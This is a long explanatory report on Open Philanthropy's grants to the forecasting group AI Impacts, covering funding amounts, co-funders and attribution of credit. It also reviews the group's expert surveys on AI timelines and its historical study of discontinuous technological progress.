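# Open Philanthropy's grants to AI Impacts, 2016 to 2026

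## AI Impacts and the six grants

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that studies when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what it might do. Katja Grace, who is still its lead researcher, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2014. AI Impacts says it began as an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument, and that the founders turned to AI risk when they noticed how little anyone had researched or written about a subject that affected so many decisions, including their own. Much of its work since then has been collecting and organizing evidence, for instance on trends in computing hardware or past cases of sudden technological change, and it has become known for surveys that ask AI researchers for forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, lists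 six grants to the group, totaling $1,511,893.

The case for funding such work rests on AI timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Grace (2015) argued in *Supporting AI Impacts* that AI matters enormously, that forecasting is a neglected part of preparing for it, and that cheap projects could improve the forecasts. Timelines are fairly directly useful to funders because the value of a research program can depend on how much time remains. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisors about the highly theoretical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the same field. They strongly agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. A funder confident that transformative AI was further off would have had less reason to discount the research.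 Adam Gleave, a manager of the smaller Long-Term Future Fund, argued in its *September 2020* (2020) that research on how AI will develop helps funders decide which projects to support, and when. AI Impacts names philanthropists among its intended readers.

### The grants

Five of the six grants were for general support, which AI Impacts could spend on any of its work. The other was for an expert survey. Open Philanthropy usually "recommends" a grant, and the money comes from a separate fund or from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures therefore keeps its own record of some of these grants.

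MIRI is a second intermediary, on the receiving side. AI Impacts has no charitable status of its own, so MIRI, a registered charity, acts as its fiscal host, receiving and administering money for it. AI Impacts asks donors to make checks payable to MIRI and to write "For AI Impacts" on the memo line so that MIRI knows where to direct the money. A grant "via MIRI" therefore does not fund MIRI's own research, about which Open Philanthropy had strong reservations.

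| Award date | Amount | Term | Purpose | Named investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $32,000 | Not stated | General support | None |
| June 2018 | $100,000 | Two years | General support, via MIRI (discretionary) | Daniel Dewey |
| November 2020 | $50,000 | Not stated | General support, via MIRI | Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra |
| June 2022 | $364,893 | Not stated | General support | None |
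| August 2023 | $345,000 | Not stated | Expert Survey on Progress in AI | None |
| 2023 | $620,000 | Two years | General support | None |

Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support* gives the date of the first grant. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* gives the date of the fourth and places the third in November 2020. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* dates the survey grant to August 2023 and notes that the amount changed in March 2024, but does not include the earlier figure. The date of the $620,000 award is less certain. Open Philanthropy put the year in the grant's title, but the month appears only in a third-party database, Longterm Wiki, whose *General Support of AI Impacts* also gives August 2023 for this award.

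Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $182,000 in the three grants up to 2020 and $1,329,893, or 88% of the total, in the three from June 2022 onwards. Of the two grants with a stated term, the 2018 grant was worth $50,000 a year and the 2023 grant $310,000 a year. At most 12% of Open Philanthropy's money supported work that AI Impacts finished before the middle of 2022, which includes its first expert survey and most of its research on technological discontinuities.

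### What Open Philanthropy said about its reasons

Open Philanthropy published almost nothing about why it made these grants. For the first, it wrote that AI Impacts planned to work on strategic questions related to potential risks from advanced AI, and it used nearly the same sentence for the 2018 and 2020 grants. By 2023 the description was even vaguer. The public case for the $620,000 award is three sentences long and describes the work only by saying that AI Impacts "works to answer questions about the future of artificial intelligence." Open Philanthropy described the survey grant in the same terms, adding only the note about the changed amount. It did not estimate what the work might achieve, mention any doubts, or explain why it chose $620,000.

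Open Philanthropy's account of its 2016 decision to recommend $500,000 to MIRI runs to several thousand words. MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors reviewed each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews of the same four. Daniel Dewey, who later investigated the 2018 grant to AI Impacts, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

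Open Philanthropy judged the MIRI output it reviewed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It said it had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years and decided against it. It gave $500,000 anyway because its assessment was uncertain, few other people worked on the problem, and MIRI had been early in describing it. It also listed reservations, including that MIRI's way of communicating had put off mainstream AI researchers. Outsiders can use this explanation to argue that the grant was a mistake or too small, but they can't do the same for the AI Impacts grants because Open Philanthropy stated no reasoning for them.

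The comparison is a little unfair, because Open Philanthropy wrote so much about MIRI only after finding the group unusually hard to assess and expecting other donors to want a frank opinion. But grant size does not explain the difference, since the 2023 general support grant to AI Impacts was larger than the 2016 grant to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy's public silence about the grants is also weak evidence of how carefully it investigated them. An investigator usually wrote up the case for each grant for internal discussion, and larger grants received closer scrutiny. According to Open Philanthropy, a typical investigation lasted one to three months and took two to ten hours of the applicant's time, though a week or less could be enough for a small grant or an organization that staff knew well. Written cases for the AI Impacts grants therefore presumably exist, though some may be short.

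Open Philanthropy knew this organization well. Paul Christiano, the co-founder of AI Impacts, was one of the four technical advisors in the MIRI review. In that review, Open Philanthropy disclosed that it concentrated on recent papers partly because Christiano might have worked on the older ones. Its notes on the AI Impacts grants contain no similar disclosure, and it is unclear whether Christiano had any say in those grants.

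The 2018 grant is the only one of the six that Open Philanthropy labeled discretionary. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* sets out the rule for such grants, which applied to program officers, the staff who run a funding area. At least 90% of an officer's grantmaking had to consist of grants that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more about them. Up to 10% could go to discretionary grants, which did not have to meet that standard and went through a much shorter approval process, with basic checks against creating risks for Open Philanthropy itself. In an earlier version of the rule, from Open Philanthropy, the people whose agreement counted were Holden Karnofsky, the executive director, and Cari Tuna of Good Ventures. Dewey could therefore make the $100,000 grant largely on personal judgment. Senior staff need not have formed a view of AI Impacts, so the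 label does not imply that any of them disliked the idea.

### The other funders

Other organizations funded AI Impacts before Open Philanthropy did, and for several years Open Philanthropy was not its largest funder. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Together, the grants could pay a part-time researcher until September 2016. Open Philanthropy's first grant, of $32,000, arrived in December 2016.

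In September 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the pooled donation funds called Effective Altruism Funds, gave AI Impacts $75,000. The fund said this was about a fifth of AI Impacts' budget, which implies a budget of about $375,000. Open Philanthropy's $50,000 grant two months later would have covered about 13% of a budget that size.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, was the most persistent of the other backers. In the second half of 2023 it recommended $341,000 in general support for AI Impacts, of which $179,000 came from Tallinn and $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023) also lists the $162,000. MIRI was again the receiving charity, which suggests it was still hosting AI Impacts when Open Philanthropy made its last two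 awards.

The figures for earlier years are secondhand. Longterm Wiki lists six more general support grants that appear to come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, from $70,000 in October 2019 to $546,000 in July 2022. Together they total about $979,000, which would bring the fund's total to roughly $1.32 million. The $250,000 figure for the Future Fund, the short-lived philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, comes from a volunteer-edited wiki on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. That wiki lists over $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022, while the Longterm Wiki entries before that month total $433,000.

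The figures are rough, but they are good enough to compare the funders. In the EA Forum tally of mid-2022, Open Philanthropy is third, with just over $180,000, behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund. That sum matches its first three grants, so the tally must leave out the June 2022 award, which tripled Open Philanthropy's giving to AI Impacts. Identifiable grants from all these sources over the whole period come to about $3.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave 47%. Its true share is probably lower, because the total excludes contributions from others AI Impacts thanks, including private donors, the Centre for Effective Altruism and a company called Fathom Computing.

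### Why one report cannot be credited to one grant

When several funders give general support at once, their money goes into a shared budget that pays the salaries. If a researcher spent 2020 studying the history of technological jumps, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Tallinn would each have paid for part of that work. One way to assign credit is by share of the budget. In a year when Open Philanthropy supplied $50,000, this would give it about an eighth of the credit for everything the group did, regardless of quality.

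A funder deciding whether its grant was worthwhile usually wants to know what would not have been done without it. The grant could have made a large difference if $50,000 allowed AI Impacts to keep a researcher it would otherwise have lost, or none if someone else would have filled the gap. These funders did pay attention to one another. The Long-Term Future Fund tried to give established organizations a "fair share" of their budgets, in part to make coordination with other donors easier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund settled its 2023 amounts after seeing those of Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program that Tallinn also financed, to avoid accidentally over-funding anyone. AI Impacts received nothing from Lightspeed, but since funders took each other's grants into account, the other grants to AI Impacts might well have been larger if one had not been made.

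There is some evidence against full replacement. Gleave did not expect sharply diminishing returns from further money in 2020, and AI Impacts said at one point that it was not fully funded through 2023. Both statements suggest that extra money paid for extra research, though neither identifies which research.

The $345,000 survey grant is the easiest to connect to a result, since Open Philanthropy gave it for a stated purpose. Even this connection is imprecise, because staff paid from general support could also work on the survey. Another funder had also paid for survey work. Longterm Wiki lists a grant for rerunning the 2016 survey that is not among Open Philanthropy's six.

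### After the two-year award

If the August 2023 date is right, the $620,000 was due to last until about August 2025. No other grant seems to have followed. Open Philanthropy's list showed no seventh grant in November 2025, and in May 2026 Longterm Wiki showed none from Open Philanthropy after August 2023.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, to signal that it wanted to advise many donors besides Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that its mission was unchanged and that it would keep funding AI safety work, so the new name does not explain the lack of a renewal. Whether AI Impacts applied for one is not public.

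AI Impacts has shrunk since the last awards. In October 2023 it had four full-time staff: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. By late 2026 it counted all four among its past contributors, and Grace was the only researcher left, with two people in support roles.

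## The 2016 survey and the research on discontinuities and timelines

AI Impacts ran its first expert survey, and began its research on sudden technological change, before Open Philanthropy's first grant.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reported the results of a survey of machine learning researchers about what they expected of AI. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who worked at Oxford and Yale. They tried to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) responded.

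Most respondents forecast the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." A smaller group forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than humans. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording, which told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also told them to think about feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arrive while most people still had jobs.

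The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. It gave FAOL a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) later put the 2016 forecast for FAOL at 2136, about 75 years after HLMI.

Individual answers varied widely around these averages. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

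The survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years. One of these was outperforming professional game testers on every Atari game, with a median forecast of 8.8 years, or early 2025. In April 2020 AI Impacts noted that DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual research benchmark.

The survey's response rate was 21%, so the people who answered may have held different opinions from those who did not. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and called the differences small. But respondents averaged about 2,740 citations against 4,528 for non-respondents, and 8.6 years in the field against 11.1, and neither difference looks like chance. This probably had little effect on the HLMI date, because neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's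 forecast. A bias towards people with strong views about AI is harder to rule out, though the team tried to limit it by leaving the topic out of the invitation.

Machine learning conference authors might also differ from other AI experts, though the evidence on this point is better. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked a broader group a nearly identical question and got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. The comparable median in the 2016 survey was 2057.

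### Why the 75-year gap is puzzling

The forecasts put full automation of labor (FAOL) decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do the tasks that make up every job.

The gap also appears in the plain medians, so it doesn't come from the way the team combined the answers. Among respondents asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the median answer was 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL. Among those asked for the chance within 20 years, it was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. Respondents also expected automating the job of AI researcher to take 50 years, longer than they gave for HLMI, which covers every task.

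One explanation is a framing effect, in which the way a question is asked changes the answers. The FAOL question came last, after respondents had made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The median for that occupation was 100 years. Having just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate, respondents may have given a similar date for all jobs, whereas "every task" doesn't bring a particular obstacle to mind.

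In the 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues add that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that respondents may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected. They say they do not know what explains the gap. Until someone explains it, the survey can't supply a single date for human-level AI, and anyone who cites 2061 without 2136 is reporting the answer to only one of the two questions.

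### Who paid for the survey

Researchers completed the survey between May 3 and June 28, 2016. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to AI Impacts that December, so the grant did not pay for the fieldwork. AI Impacts was then partly funded by 2015 grants from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* nevertheless thanks the Open Philanthropy Project, along with those two institutes, for supporting the work. The $32,000 grant may have paid for some of the analysis and writing, since the team was still collecting data on its respondents' careers in February 2017 and released the paper that May. But the acknowledgements give no amount or date, and three of the five authors did not work at AI Impacts, so the support could also have reached the project another way.

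### How AI Impacts measured sudden progress

The median respondent in 2016 gave a 20% chance that HLMI would bring explosive technological improvement within two years. AI Impacts looked for evidence about sudden change in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), written mainly by Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, collects cases in which a technology may have leapt ahead of its trend. If AI did the same, power could shift abruptly and with little warning, so the likelihood of a leap affects which preparations are worth making.

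The researchers started with about ninety suggestions, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. These came from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for graphs with abrupt bends. AI Impacts also offered bounties of $50 to $500 for a strong example, according to the magazine Discover. For each case they investigated, the researchers chose one or more metrics, favoring those that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily found data. They avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the rate at which one grocery store delivered seltzer to Grace's street. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. The published collection covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size and deaths from syphilis.

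The next step was to decide how fast each trend had been moving before each new record. The researchers usually treated progress as linear or exponential and took the average rate over the relevant stretch of history. They could then express a jump in years:

*size of jump = (new record − previous record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the previous record*

For an exponential trend, they counted the years of growth that the new record would have needed at the earlier percentage rate.

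Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show how the calculation works. The first, discovered in 1911, worked only below about 4 kelvin. By 1986 the record had reached 35 kelvin, an average gain of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic called yttrium barium copper oxide raised it to 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* records a discontinuity of 140 years.

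AI Impacts called a jump of at least ten years moderate and one of at least a hundred years large. A jump counted as robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it. The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can cause a jump in several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes each event.

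| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Transatlantic telegraph of 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Transatlantic telegraph of 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
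| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

AI Impacts first published the investigation in February 2015, before any of Open Philanthropy's grants. Work continued until at least 2019, when the researchers made the methods more consistent across cases, and the main results came out in April 2020. The two-year 2018 grant covered this final stretch, so it is the grant most likely to have contributed to the main results. The November 2020 grant came too late to do so.

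### What the jumps imply for AI

Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than expected, though still not very common. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. At that rate, any given measure of AI progress would have roughly a 3% chance of such a jump over 30 years. Because AI progress has many measures, the chance that at least one of them jumps is higher.

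Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The superconductor temperature record, for instance, went from rising by 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7. If AI followed this pattern, a jump would be a reason to expect further fast progress. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking.

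AI Impacts acknowledges that it went looking for jumps, and it treats these frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. That bound is uncertain because the researchers examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps. Their aim was to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when such jumps tend to happen, and they did not draw a random sample. Grace lists what a more random sample would show as an open question.

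The choice of metric matters at least as much. Measured by energy per weight, the first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives. Measured by cost, they may not have been an advance at all. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost $16,800 for each ton of TNT it was equivalent to, while the same energy from TNT itself cost about $10,400. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bomb, since the TNT figure covers only the explosive material.)

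AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. This fits the wider collection of trends, in which the 16 that measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each and the other 22 averaged 0.7. If so, a leap on one narrow AI benchmark would be less surprising than a leap in the economic value of AI as a whole. This is only modest comfort, because nuclear weapons changed the world greatly without making explosions cheaper.

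Some results also depend on the curve a researcher fits to the past. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic curve is steeper and matches the growth in the size of warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships. Grace admits the data contains errors but would be surprised if more work added or removed more than three of the ten events.

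There is little evidence from AI itself. AI Impacts checked two AI trends and found no jump of ten years' progress in either. The ratings of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that drew attention to deep learning in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend in labeling images, but that trend covered only two years.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. The Washington Monument counts as a large jump, although it was less than 20% taller than the tallest pyramid, because the height record had barely moved for thousands of years. In AI, four years of progress arriving at once could be dramatic and still not count as even a "moderate" jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum post, separates discontinuous progress from progress that is continuous but fast. AI Impacts similarly accepts that in an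 intelligence explosion, where AI speeds up its own improvement, each step might be only a little faster than the last, yet people would experience something much like a jump. Its historical work is therefore weak evidence about whether AI progress will be slow.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers arguments that AI might be more prone to jumps than other technologies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across the board.) AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing, but regarded the question as open. One argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple insight, so finding it would produce a leap. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things and large jumps are still rare. Another argument is that once one AGI exists, its makers can quickly run a huge number of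 copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that the copies usually replace copies of something only slightly worse, so copying could make an existing jump bigger but could not cause one.

AI Impacts is less persuasive on uneven skills. A machine can fully replace a worker only when it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than humans at some parts. AI Impacts answers that this should happen whenever one process replaces another, so it must seldom cause large jumps, because large jumps are rare. But at least two of its ten events happened in much this way. Airplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the transatlantic record, because they could not fly far enough. When their range reached the width of the ocean in 1919, they crossed it about four times faster than the best passenger liner. Much the same happened with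 long-range missiles in 1957.

AI Impacts had verified only about five historical jumps when it wrote this assessment, which called the base rate "extremely low." Grace's 2020 conclusion is more reliable because it draws on the larger collection.

### Research on timelines

AI Impacts also tried to improve on the usual way of estimating AI timelines, which is to ask experts for a date. *AI Timeline Surveys*, published on January 10, 2015, collected twelve earlier surveys about human-level AI and treated their slightly different definitions as equivalent so that readers could compare the answers. In a 1972 poll, 67 experts split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, and the 20-year predictions turned out to be wrong. Another survey covered just 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, who may well have been more optimistic than most researchers.

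This kind of review helped to shape the 2016 survey. The team consulted the earlier surveys and started from a definition by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The new definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date in the 2016 survey was 2057, later than the medians of 2035 to 2050 in earlier surveys, probably at least partly because the new definition was harder to meet.

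The 2016 survey also asked researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. This method, which the economist Robin Hanson had used before, gives an estimate of the time remaining without asking for a date. If someone had worked in a subfield for six years, the median in the survey, and thought it had come a fifth of the way, the rest would take another 24 years at the same pace.

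The method's advantage is that it asks people about progress they have seen. But it assumes a constant pace, and 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, while 10% said it had been faster in the first. The method may therefore give dates that are too late. Reaching human level in separate subfields is also not the same as reaching HLMI. When AI Impacts repeated the exercise in 2023, the median projection was 19 years, much closer to that year's direct forecast for HLMI than to the one for FAOL.

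Open Philanthropy's money did not pay for the collection of surveys, which appeared almost two years before the first grant, or for gathering the 2016 answers about subfields. AI Impacts was still updating its page of survey results in 2017, so the first grant may have paid for some of those updates.

Open Philanthropy was also studying AI timelines. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) summarized the evidence to inform its investigation of risks from advanced AI. Muehlhauser last updated the study in July 2016, five months before Open Philanthropy's first grant to AI Impacts, so other funders had paid for any AI Impacts research he used.

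## The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, under the name Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It kept almost all the questions the same to track how opinion changed. The timing turned out to be useful because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds.

### A larger sample

The 2022 survey went to people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, the same two conferences as in 2016. AI Impacts split the list of authors with another survey team and wrote to a random half, about 4,271 people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, a rate of 17%.

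In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and tried to reach every author from the previous year. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15% (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

The new venues don't seem to have shifted the results by bringing in people with different opinions. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were about three months apart. Their dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) were about six years apart, which is small for a forecast that reaches into the next century.

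The team wanted answers from people with no special interest in the subject, so the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress." AI Impacts announced the survey in advance and then sent at least four reminders. Reminders seem to raise response rates a lot. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, gives rates of 8–9% for the invitations she tried out in 2022, compared with about 17% after several reminders.

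In a 2023 pilot, AI Impacts offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the people it had first asked to answer for free. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so the payment was equivalent to nearly $190 an hour.

Most respondents saw only some of the questions. In 2023 each person forecast four of 39 narrow tasks, and 1,714 people gave usable forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. The survey software assigned questions at random, so each group is a fair sample of all respondents. Splitting the questions this way kept the survey short and let the team test whether a question's wording changed the answers. It also meant that different people gave the HLMI and FAOL dates, so no respondent had to reconcile the two.

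### What paid for each round

The FTX Future Fund had promised to pay for the 2022 survey. Its first public update (FTX Future Fund, 2022) listed a grant of up to $250,000 for AI Impacts to rerun the 2016 survey, analyze the answers and publish them. Longterm Wiki also lists a grant for rerunning the survey, presumably the same one. FTX then collapsed, and AI Impacts never received the money. Stewart and Grace (2022) put the cost of paying the participants at around $30,000, and offered the funder's share of "moral credit" to anyone willing to cover it.

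The EA Forum's tally included the missing $250,000 grant as support for AI Impacts. Excluding that grant raises Open Philanthropy's share of the group's identifiable grants from 47% to about 51%.

AI Impacts must have paid the 2022 participants out of its general funds, and some of that money was probably Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy awarded its $364,893 general support grant in June 2022, the month the survey opened. Stewart and Grace say the grant supported the group for three months, longer than the roughly eight weeks needed to collect the answers and publish the first results. They also mention $546,000 that Jaan Tallinn had "just" given in December, listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations*. That money came too late for the fieldwork, but it could have paid for later analysis and preparing the next round. Open Philanthropy's grant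 may have kept the staff employed while they ran the 2022 survey, but AI Impacts went ahead expecting someone else to pay for it.

The funding for the 2023 survey is easier to trace, because Open Philanthropy awarded $345,000 specifically for an expert survey two months before the fieldwork began. In the FAQ, Grace says that respondents received roughly $100,000, or $50 each for about 2,000 people, which is about 29% of the grant. There were fewer payments than respondents, perhaps because some people didn't claim the reward and the payment service didn't allow some others to receive it.

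AI Impacts has not published a budget for the other $245,000. Some of it presumably paid for staff time to find 20,000 email addresses, test new questions in interviews, send payments to many countries and write a 48-page paper. Some may have gone towards the 2024 survey, since the March 2024 change to the grant amount came five months after the 2023 survey closed. If the whole grant went to the 2023 survey, that survey cost about $124 per respondent.

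The journal paper covers both rounds and lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its funders, but does not state how much each contributed or to which round. Open Philanthropy has a good claim to credit for the 2023 survey and a weaker, shared claim for the 2022 survey. Even the 2023 survey may not have depended on this grant, since AI Impacts says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find.

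### How many answers become one date

For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero in the present and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers control its shape. They then averaged everyone's curves:

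*F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] ÷ N*

Here *F₁(t)* is the first person's probability that the milestone will have arrived by year *t*, and *N* is the number of people. The headline date is the year when the average, *F(t)*, reaches 50%.

If only two people had answered, and one thought HLMI was 90% likely by 2047 while the other thought it was 10% likely, the average would be 50%. The combined forecast would then be 2047, although neither person thought the chance by that year was close to 50%. Averaging the years by which each person thought HLMI was 50% likely would usually give a different result. If those years were 2035 and 2095, the average would be 2065.

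Averaging the curves limits the effect of extreme answers. Some people wrote "never" or "infinity," which the team recorded in 2023 as 100 million years. Such an answer adds almost nothing to the average curve in this century, whereas even one would make an average of dates meaningless. The disadvantage is that a combined date can look like a consensus when there isn't one. The larger sample in 2023 gave a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but Grace and colleagues note that individual predictions had not converged.

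The combined date also depends on how the team asked the question. Half the respondents got a fixed-probabilities version, which asked how many years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got a fixed-years version, which asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and the second group's after 34.

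This framing effect is larger than the change in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. The fixed-years version also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and weight them equally, which gives the published forecast of 24 years, or 2047. A reader could reasonably take the 2023 forecast to be any year from 2040 to 2057. Comparisons between rounds are more reliable, because each round used the same two versions.

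### When respondents expected human-level AI

| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. (AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure as 2059, but small changes to the code and data cleaning later made it 2060.) Sampling error is unlikely to explain the shift. Among people who got the fixed-probabilities version, the typical date moved about 12 years earlier, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years. Even the fixed-years version, which produces later dates, gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

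The date for FAOL moved even further, by 48 years, but it was still 69 years after the date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues offer two more possible reasons for this gap, based on their experience testing the questions. People may think of physical work when they imagine automating an occupation but not a task. They may also take "full automation" to mean that employers have actually replaced the workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

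Respondents seem to have thought their own kind of work was especially hard to automate. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of science and healthcare. The forecast for fully automating the job of AI researcher moved about 25 years earlier between the two rounds, more than for the other three occupations in the survey, but it was still later than the forecast for HLMI.

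The forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to try. Respondents in 2023 gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, including building a website that handles payments and writing a song that could pass for Taylor Swift's. They expected research to take longer, forecasting 19 years for writing a publishable machine learning paper, 22 for routinely proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal and 27 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

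Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and for 15 of them the date had become later. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had also become later. Respondents therefore gave an earlier date than in 2016 for machines doing everything, even though they gave later dates for many of the particular things machines would have to do.

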